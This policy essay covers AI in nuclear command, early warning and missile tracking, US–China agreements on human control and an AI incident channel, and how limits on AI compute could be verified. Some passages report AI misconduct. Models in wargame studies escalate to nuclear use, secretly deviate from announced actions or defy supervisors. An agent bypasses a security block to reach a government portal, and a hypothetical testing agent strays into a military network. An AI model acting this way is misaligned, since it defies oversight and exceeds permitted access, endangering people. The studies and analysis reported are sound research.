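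The odds that an alarm is real also depend on politics. If a crisis raised the yearly chance of a real attack to 1 in 100, an alarm from the old system would be real about 9% of the time and one from the new system about 91%. Sensors can't measure the chance of an attack, and there are no past nuclear missile attacks from which to estimate it. Petrov's best argument, that nobody would start a war with five missiles, didn't come from satellite data either. It wasn't foolproof, since an enemy might start by firing a few missiles at command posts.

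Adding a second source of evidence can help more than improving the first. Suppose that when the satellites raise a false alarm, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the radars also falsely show an attack. Using the original yearly chance of attack, an alarm from both would be real 50% of the time with the old satellites and 99% with the new ones. But the radars' mistakes have to be independent of the satellites' mistakes. If the same AI program interprets both sets of data, one flaw could produce a false alarm in both, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence of an attack.

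It would take about 3,000 years without a false alarm to confirm from experience alone that the new false-alarm rate was as low as 1 in 1,000 a year, by the same rule that applied to the Pentagon's tank-hunting drone. Engineers can replay old sensor data and simulate attacks, but the next false alarm may have a cause that nobody has thought to simulate. In 1979, American warning centres reacted to a simulated attack from a training exercise that had been loaded into the live system. In 1980, a faulty computer chip caused a false alarm.

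### Tracking a rival's missiles

A country that can hide some of its nuclear missiles on submarines and trucks doesn't have to act on a doubtful alarm, because those missiles should survive a real attack and it can retaliate later. Better tracking of the missiles could take away this reason to wait.

AI can search far more satellite images than human analysts can, and combine them with radio signals and other data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Chinese company, MizarVision, claims it can track the transport of American medium-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific "in real time". The claim is advertising, and the company doesn't disclose where it gets its data. The United States has the same interest in finding China's mobile nuclear missiles.

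A truck-mounted launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 5,000 square kilometres one hour after a satellite last detected it. If satellites pass every five minutes, the area shrinks to about 35 square kilometres. Even then, a long-range missile takes around half an hour to arrive, by which time the launcher could be 20 kilometres away. An attacker would therefore need to keep tracking it and redirect the missile in flight, or already have armed drones nearby.

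Suppose country B has 100 mobile missiles and believes that ten survivors would be enough to deter country A. At first, A can find and destroy 80% of them, so 20 would survive. A then improves its software until it can find and destroy 99%, leaving one survivor on average. The software never misidentifies another vehicle as a launcher, and A may have no intention of attacking, but B is much less safe than before because its ability to retaliate now depends on A choosing not to attack first.

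B could respond by building more missiles, but it would need 1,000 to expect ten survivors. It could plan to launch as soon as its warning system reported an attack. It could also let officers in the field launch without orders from the capital. Launching on warning would be especially dangerous for both countries. B's leaders would have to decide whether to launch on an alarm that was probably false, and A's accurate tracking software would make them more likely to launch because they would expect to lose their missiles if they waited.

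In a speech to Nobel laureates, Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, argues that continuous tracking, together with autonomous weapons that loiter near nuclear forces, could push states towards striking first or building more missiles (Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*).

A cannot solve the problem with technical assurance. Publishing excellent test results would alarm B further, and B would probably not believe poor ones. B may also overestimate A's abilities and take the same dangerous steps even if A's software doesn't work.

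B has safer options, such as tunnels, camouflage and decoys. If it mixed 900 convincing decoys with its 100 launchers, A would have to attack 1,000 targets. Submarines are even harder to find because light and radio waves don't travel far through seawater. Searchers rely mainly on sound, and software can't recover a sound that never reached a microphone. A would also have to find every submarine at roughly the same time. If B kept four at sea and A had an independent 90% chance of finding each, A would have only a 66% chance of finding all four, and few leaders would risk a nuclear war on those odds.

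Tracking can also calm a rival's fears. In a crisis, images of B's launchers parked in their garages might convince A that B wasn't preparing to attack. Kimball proposes a freeze on long-range launchers among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and says states could check it from a distance. To check the freeze, A would need an accurate count every few weeks, whereas an attack would require the current position of every launcher. A state could therefore help verify a freeze with much less tracking than it would need for a first strike, but a rival would have trouble telling which of these capabilities it was building.

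### Carrying orders

Leaders have less reason to hurry if they trust that their orders will get through after an attack. AI could help by routing messages around damaged links or detecting intruders in the network. Scharre and Depp (2026) mention cybersecurity as one area of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) where the Pentagon has continued to introduce AI, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*.

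But a connected network can also make interference with conventional forces look like an attack on nuclear command. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon plan to link sensors and forces across all the armed services, using AI to help interpret the data. One of the plan's five lines of work is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. If China hacked this network during a war over Taiwan to delay American aircraft, American officers might see the interference in a system that also carried nuclear orders and conclude that China was trying to prevent retaliation. A separate nuclear network would make that misunderstanding less likely.

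An automated system could also send the launch order itself. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders, though by most accounts a small crew of officers still had to act first. Such a system could make a crisis more stable, because leaders who feared a sudden attack on the capital would not need to launch early.

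Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier experiments suggested that a threat backed by an automated system may be more credible because people have less control over the system. If a leader no longer decides whether to carry out the threat, an enemy can't count on that leader backing down.

A fully automatic system would also have no one in Petrov's position to judge that an alarm was false. If it had the improved false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, it would have about a 3% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake within 30 years. Perry World House notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, although they haven't formally committed to renouncing one.

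### Advising leaders

AI is more likely to influence a nuclear decision through the information that reaches decision-makers. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, provided that governments understand the risks better. A good system might show a president which sensors had reported an attack, which had not, and what the radars should detect within five minutes if the attack were real. It could also show that an alarm of this kind was probably false, which would counter people's tendency to trust a reliable system too much.

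Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, warns in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI throughout the nuclear command system, and in the conventional systems that feed it, may create false confidence in what leaders are told. By the time a report reaches a president, several programs may have sorted, translated and summarised the evidence. An early guess may by then look like a fact, and officers prone to automation bias may not go back to check it.

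A similar incident occurred outside the nuclear command system in the spring of 2026. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated during the Iran war, and American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation (Geo News, *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship*, 2026).

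Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, considers this a more realistic path to catastrophe than the rogue AI that worries much of the industry. The title probably overstates the danger, since a mistaken boarding could well have ended with an apology. People also caught the mistake in time, but they had longer than Petrov did, and enough people had already passed the report along to set an operation in motion.

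Leaders may also start to distrust accurate information. In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of the same command, said that adversaries with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). A president who had seen several convincing fakes might dismiss a real image showing that the enemy's missiles were still in their garages.

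### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models recommend in a crisis by having them play national leaders. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack). In each run, one model made the decisions for eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 kinds of action that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each combination of model and scenario ten times.

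In the simulations, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat used them in 0.13% to 0.21% of their actions, depending on the scenario. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." All five models are now obsolete, so the rates matter less than the large gap between GPT-4 with and without safety training.

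*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,400 simulations with 12 later models. Its four scenarios, two of them wars, put the models under pressure to take a catastrophic action. Most models did so, at rates between 13% and 99%. Fujimoto and Benz note that some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. The results show that models can behave this way under pressure, but can't be used to estimate how often they would without it.

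In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total and seven kinds of crisis. On each turn, a model announced an intended action and then secretly chose its actual one, which could be different. Claude escalated to tactical nuclear use or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 did so in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

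The game also included occasional accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's action with a more extreme one and told only that model. Two games reached all-out nuclear war after an accident escalated a drastic step that GPT-5.2 had chosen. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to make 9,514 questions. They asked eight models each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, but chose to use them in less than 2%.

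Part of the difference comes from the length of Payne's games. They averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of games that long. The rest probably comes mostly from the design of the studies. Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating, and every game ended with a winner, while Jensen's models answered one question at a time. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so a change of model can't explain the whole gap.

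Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often answered the same question differently. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An adviser who asked only once wouldn't see this variation. If a model recommended a nuclear threat 20% of the time and five staff officers each asked it separately, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of them got that recommendation.

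Seemingly minor changes, such as which country a model advises or which language it reasons in, can also affect its recommendations. The average rate of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, although some of this gap may reflect real policy differences. An earlier test, described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), had found models most aggressive when they played the United States. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

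There is little evidence on how people would compare with models in making nuclear decisions. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis, and the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', but the exercise had no nuclear options. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players, so their studies can't show whether a model would make a nuclear decision worse than one made by an unaided human staff.

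The experiments also provide almost no evidence about warning, communications or tracking. Software that looks for missile exhaust in satellite data is likely to be a specialised program, and its errors have little to do with how a chatbot acts in the role of a president. Even when using a model for advice, a military would give it specific instructions, restricted tasks and secret documents, and officers could reject its suggestions. These differences could improve the advice, or make people trust it more.

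Jensen and colleagues point out that their questions had no option to ask for more information, consult allies or signal privately. In a false alarm, waiting for more information may be the best response. A more useful experiment would put experienced officers through a simulated false alarm, some with an AI adviser and some without, and measure whether the adviser made them more or less likely to wait.

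### What the nuclear powers have said

According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has stated in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Governments have said much less about the software that would inform those humans.

The United States has been the most open about using AI. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission because they help interpret large amounts of data. Scharre and Depp wrote in June that at the Pentagon, AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. The two accounts are compatible because Strategic Command can use AI to analyse intelligence without putting it into the system that carries launch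 orders. In a 2026 report to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions.

Russia told the same treaty members in May 2026 that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", and called this approach an "immutable constant". It did not say what AI its warning system uses. China has joined the United States in affirming human control over nuclear use, but appears to have published little about AI in its own command system. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says all three countries are racing to put AI into their nuclear command systems to process information faster, but doesn't describe particular Chinese or Russian programs.

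A country could keep all these promises and still have a false alarm like the one in 1983, which the officer on duty might this time believe. Kimball therefore also wants "firebreaks" that would physically separate warning software from launch systems and keep AI from choosing nuclear targets. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed state to review its own systems for new ways AI could cause an accident. A government could do this without showing a rival anything, and the rival would still benefit if the review prevented a false alarm.

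Neither measure would help country B hide its missiles. The firebreaks apply to a state's own command system, but country A could run its tracking software in an ordinary intelligence agency, with humans making every decision.

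## US–China statements on human control and the AI incident channel

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Two months later, after another meeting in Shenzhen, Trump's treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in other military decisions. Chinese accounts confirm the first two agreements, but China does not appear to have confirmed the third.

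### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

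Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Trade negotiators then took it up. According to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that September. The Americans proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

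According to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026), a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 24 September to confirm Bessent's statement that the two sides had agreed on an emergency hotline. In its summary of that week's summit, the White House more vaguely promised "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. CCTV News confirmed in October that both sides had agreed to the channel. It also quoted Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, as saying he understood that the channel was already running. Neither government appears to have published who answers it, when it is staffed, or which incidents call for its use.

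The White House also promised another exchange on AI "by November 2026". Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, which fulfilled the promise if their meeting counts as the exchange. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session between officials.

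The Shenzhen summit produced little in writing. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

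Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day, and the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full, doesn't mention AI or extend to Russia the American and Chinese pledge on human control of nuclear weapons.

### What each government says it agreed

The American and Chinese accounts match closely for 2024 and less closely after that.

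| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents" | The countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", which "must be kept under human control" |
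| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans "always" involved in military decisions; no autonomy for "major military actions" (Bessent) | The countries should guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control; nothing on military use |

The September accounts use different names for the technology. Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, and on 29 September he ordered the US government to call it "super intelligence", or SI. According to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), China kept the old term but said it respected the American one. The difference could cause confusion during an incident. If a simple target-recognition program in a cheap drone makes a mistake, an American official could call that an SI incident, because SI now means all AI. A Chinese official reading the English text might reasonably think the channel was only for the most powerful systems.

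The gap is wider for Shenzhen. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), quotes Xi as calling for AI to remain under human control at all times, which could refer to chatbots, power stations or weapons. Bessent's version is about armed forces, but it rests on an interview with a treasury secretary, who has no authority over them.

Bessent also described the pledge in two ways. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first version covers every decision, but "involved" could require very little. A sailor who supervises an automatic gun is involved in its decisions, and arguably an officer who sends a drone to hunt tanks for an hour without approving each attack is too. On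 that reading, the Pentagon's existing directive already satisfies the pledge. If "involved" means that someone approves each attack, the United States would have to give up weapons it is spending billions of dollars to develop.

The second version is stricter about autonomy but covers fewer cases. A war could start with an incident that nobody would call a major military action until the other side fired back, such as an uncrewed patrol boat misjudging a turn and ramming a coastguard ship.

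### Why the nuclear pledge was easy to make

The United States gave up almost nothing by making the nuclear pledge, because keeping a human in the loop had been its declared policy since 2022. China had its own reason to agree, since the Communist Party insists on absolute control of the army and a machine that could launch missiles by itself would weaken that control. An American president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, would also lose power to such a machine. Each leader could therefore promise not to build one without having to trust the other.

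The pledge doesn't limit the number of missiles, their accuracy or the software that tracks the other side's launchers. It also allows AI to advise the person who decides. A program could assess the warning, list the options and recommend one, and a president who accepted the recommendation within a minute would have kept the pledge.

China's behaviour that autumn suggests the narrow wording helped secure its agreement. At the Seoul REAIM summit in September 2024, it refused to sign a text that called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Two months later in Lima, it accepted human control over the decision itself. China may also have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States, as an equal, instead of joining 60 other countries at a summit run by an American ally. Either way, the version it accepted leaves out the stage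 at which AI is most likely to influence the decision.

Outsiders could not verify even this narrow promise. A hidden automatic mode would be as hard to detect in launch software as in a drone, and no country would let a rival inspect the computers that carry its nuclear orders. The clearest evidence of a violation would be a nuclear launch, although spies might learn something before then.

The pledge could still become useful if automation grew more tempting. If American tracking improved so much that Chinese generals proposed a system to retaliate automatically after an attack killed the leadership, their opponents in Beijing could argue that Xi had publicly promised not to build one. The benefit is modest and depends on Chinese leaders caring about the promise, but neither country gives up anything by keeping the pledge.

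### An AI agent in a military network

An incident channel would have to work under more pressure. Suppose an American company's AI agent is testing a shipping firm's software for security flaws, with the firm's permission. It finds a flaw, follows a connection into a logistics network that the firm shares with the Chinese navy, and starts copying files. At 2 a.m., Chinese defenders notice a fast intruder coming from rented servers in Virginia. They can't tell whether it is an accident, ordinary spying or preparation for an attack, because all three may begin the same way.

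The first call about an AI incident might not come from the United States, because the government can't warn anyone while a US company is still unaware of what its agent has done. CCTV News reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data ran into a security block, found its own way around it, and got into a government data portal. It obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI discovered this only during a review in August, and told Australia by email on 10 September.

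So China would probably have to call first, and it might not want to, because a call would reveal that the defenders had seen the intruder, and perhaps which computers they monitor. If the intruder were spying for the United States, the defenders might learn more by watching it quietly. They would also need to know whom to call. The channel grew out of trade talks, so a Chinese naval officer might have to go through superiors in Beijing to reach the office that deals with the US Treasury. The Treasury would then have to find an American agency that could identify the company.

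Once the two sides were talking, the Americans could safely share some facts, such as when the agent started, which addresses it used and when the company would shut it off. They would be more reluctant to share the agent's full record of its work, which might contain the shipping firm's secrets and show other governments how to use the agent as a weapon. The record would also describe the security flaw, which American spies might be using elsewhere. The Chinese wouldn't want to list the files the agent had reached.

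The Chinese would also have to decide what to believe. Suppose they start out thinking that the intrusion is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. They expect the Americans, once caught, to call it an accident 90% of the time if it was one and 80% of the time if it wasn't. After they hear that explanation,

chance that it was deliberate = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 47%.

The explanation barely changes the odds that the intrusion was deliberate, because a spy would say much the same thing. Suppose the Americans then announce that the agent will stop at 2.40 p.m., it does, and they give China the details of the flaw so that Chinese engineers can fix it. If the Chinese think the United States would do this after 95% of accidents but only 30% of deliberate intrusions, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to 22%. These steps are more convincing than the explanation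 because a spy who disclosed the flaw would lose a way into Chinese systems.

A report that arrived before China had noticed anything would be better still. If Washington volunteered reports of 60% of accidents and 5% of deliberate intrusions, a reported intrusion would have only about an 8% chance of being deliberate. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is so important that companies detect their own agents' mistakes quickly. Some companies couldn't do this, because if an agent ran on a model that anyone can download, as many Chinese models are, the model's developer would have no records of what the agent did.

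The exchange would take 11 hours, assuming two to reach the right American official, six for the company to find the account and confirm what happened, two for lawyers and senior officials to approve a reply, and one for translation. In that time the agent could finish copying everything it can reach, so the Chinese defenders would have to stop it themselves, most likely by disconnecting computers. The channel could help Chinese leaders later decide whether to retaliate, if they were willing to wait until the afternoon for the reply.

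### How earlier channels performed

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which began working that August. It carried encrypted text rather than speech, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the danger of a hasty translation.

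The hotline proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and American carriers sent aircraft to the scene. The Soviet Union had warships nearby and might have thought the United States was joining the war, so Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were for.

Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to Syria. Leaders can use a fast connection to lie as well as to threaten or explain. When Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline about the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, although Soviet forces had just killed that government's leader.

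Johnson also knew what his aircraft were doing. In the case of the AI agent, the American government would at first know less than the Chinese navy, and it would have to find out what had happened before it could explain it over a hotline.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for everyday encounters between American and Soviet warships without requiring either side to give up any ships. The two navies had often followed and harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other and signal their intentions, and it banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them.

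Dangerous encounters between the American and Soviet navies became less common after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and the two navies kept meeting even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In October 1973, roughly 150 of their ships crowded into the Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war and did not clash. The agreement may not deserve all the credit, since relations were already improving when the two sides signed it. It also failed when one side wanted a confrontation, as in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to protest their presence there.

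Similar rules for AI agents might require a company to label its agents, record their actions and keep them out of any network marked as military. But sailors on both sides could see who had aimed a gun or cut across whose path. An AI agent has no visible nationality, and a government could label a spying program as a commercial one. Intelligence agencies would also refuse to label their own AI agents. The rules might therefore work for accidents caused by law-abiding companies, which would still be useful because defenders could then treat an unlabelled intruder with more suspicion.

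China and the United States have tried both approaches, with worse results. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk. In October 2020, the two countries' defence officials held the first meeting of a crisis communications group. Zhou, in *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, thought it unusual that they talked about "crisis", since earlier talks had dealt with "accidents". In 2021, Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on Asia, complained that hotlines between the two countries had rung for hours in an empty room. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused to take a call from Lloyd Austin, the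 American defence secretary.

Rules of behaviour have also been less effective between the United States and China than they were at sea in the 1970s. In 2014 the two countries agreed on rules for encounters between their ships, and in 2015 they agreed on rules for encounters between their aircraft. The Pentagon still counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

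Part of the reason is that China objects to American patrols near its coast and doesn't want to make them safer. Chinese officials have compared crisis agreements to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. Silence can also be a way to apply pressure. A Chinese commander may also be unable to say anything until the party leadership decides on a position.

The AI channel could do better because its trade officials talk often and want things from each other. Its link to trade is also a weakness, since either government could stop answering during a tariff dispute. Operators in Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour, often passages from literature. If American and Chinese officials sent one test message a week and recorded how long the reply took, they would at least have some idea before a crisis of how reliable the channel was.

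### Whether the talks are worth having

Lonergan treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. She accepts that they have no means of verification or enforcement and would neither slow AI development nor change the balance of power. In her view, they could still reduce secrecy and make accidental escalation less likely. Both governments are racing for an advantage, but both also fear how AI could affect nuclear decisions. In 2021, China listed "strategic miscalculation" among the dangers of military AI.

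The channel is more promising as a confidence-building measure than the Shenzhen pledge. Such measures generally involve transparency, notification and monitoring (CNAS, 2021). The channel would provide notification and perhaps some transparency, but the pledge as Bessent described it provides none of the three.

Experts from the two countries have continued to meet, and their proposals are mostly modest. Tsinghua CISS, a security-policy centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that sweeping agreements may be unrealistic and that practical steps could build trust slowly. It would start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. The two governments currently disagree even about what to call AI, and the centre notes that experts have also worked on shared definitions in unofficial discussions.

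Starting with criminals makes sense because neither government wants them to succeed. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton makes a similar argument about AI that escapes human control: no country wants AI to take over, just as neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted nuclear war, which is why they cooperated to prevent it. But this shared interest doesn't extend to most military AI. Each country wants better targeting software than the other has, for example. An incident that began with a criminal could also quickly become a military matter if the victim blamed the other government.

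Brookings, the Washington think tank, distinguishes between preventing AI-related military crises and preparing to limit their damage. Prevention is harder to agree on because it requires or forbids certain behaviour. It is also hard to know where to start. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao quotes the Brookings scholar Melanie Sisson as saying that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any kind of AI crisis is.

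Preparation depends less on such estimates, because a working channel would be useful whether a drone, a cyber agent or a false intelligence report caused the incident. This favours a narrow exchange in which technical staff agree in advance on what a report should contain and how to confirm that an agent has stopped. They could rehearse the navy example in an afternoon without revealing how any weapon works.

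Xiao worries about the security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe. She thinks China and the United States have to get past this problem before they can build confidence. But the Cold War hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement both worked tolerably well while the United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons against each other, which suggests that confidence-building doesn't have to wait. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that talks need mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. It hoped the September meeting would also open a discussion about slowing the development of the most powerful AI. The dialogue and incident channel announced afterwards were much less ambitious.

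Sceptics can point out that neither government has given up much. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's statements are more favourable to rules. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for the two countries to discuss globally applicable standards. But China refused to sign the last two REAIM documents and abstained on autonomous weapons at the UN in 2025.

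Easy pledges could also make stricter commitments less likely. A government criticized for refusing a treaty can point to a presidential agreement on human involvement. Hours after Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement on television, delegates in Geneva dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from their mandate on autonomous weapons, reportedly because Russia objected. There is no evidence that the Shenzhen pledge affected the Geneva talks, and the American position there predated the pledge.

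The sceptics are right that the talks don't restrain either military, but this is a weaker objection to the incident channel, which was never meant to do so. A stronger objection is that China may not answer, as in 2023, and that American officials would then waste hours waiting for a reply through the channel. In Shenzhen the two governments agreed to write an action plan for their relationship. The channel will have a better chance of working than earlier lines if the plan names the offices responsible for it on each side, including a military one, and defines the incidents they must report.

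## Proposals to verify limits on AI computing power

The incident channel might help American and Chinese officials explain an accident, but it can't show either government what the other is building. Several research groups have worked out how governments could check part of this by monitoring the specialised chips companies use to train their largest AI models. No government has agreed to such a system. Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that existing rules on training compute, such as the European Union's extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, rely on figures that companies report themselves.

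Daley considers a fairly modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let each other check for undeclared ones. Neither country would have to stop training, but each would have some warning of what the other might soon be able to do.

### From counting chips to checking records

Suppose an AI chip can carry out 10^15 operations a second but manages only 40% of that in practice, because it spends time waiting for data. In 90 days it carries out

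0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 × 90 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

Until January 2025, the US government required developers to report runs of more than 10^26 operations. A run of that size would need about 32,000 such chips for 90 days.

Each government would first list its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would then visit, check the identity of a random sample of chips, and install cameras to show whether anyone later removed any. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that determined governments could do this within a year.

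The count of AI chips would have to be very accurate. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 1% would be about 200,000 chips, enough for six simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations each. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. It has identified the sites of only 15% of the total, but it was looking only for large sites.

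Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts supports roughly 10,000 chips, so 32,000 chips in one place would be hard to hide. A violator could instead put 9,000 chips in a smaller building and finish the same run in about 320 days.

New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three firms make the fast memory those chips need. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a secret data centre would have to use chips made before the agreement.

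A company planning a large training run would declare how much computation it would use and on which chips. It would also keep a log of everything needed to repeat the run, including the data, the code and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. To check that the log was complete, inspectors would need their own record of what the chips did, from security features inside the chips or from devices attached to them.

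Inspectors could then pick a stretch of the log at random, load the copy of the model saved at the start of that stretch into a small computing cluster that both sides trusted, and repeat the training. If the result roughly matched the next saved copy, the company had probably done the work it declared.

Inspectors may need to check only a few of a data centre's records to detect secret chip use. A data centre with 320,000 chips that secretly used 32,000 of them would have to falsify about 10% of its records, and 29 random checks would give inspectors a 95% chance of picking at least one false record. But a company can sometimes fabricate a record that passes when inspectors re-run the computation, so they would need further tests to detect forgeries.

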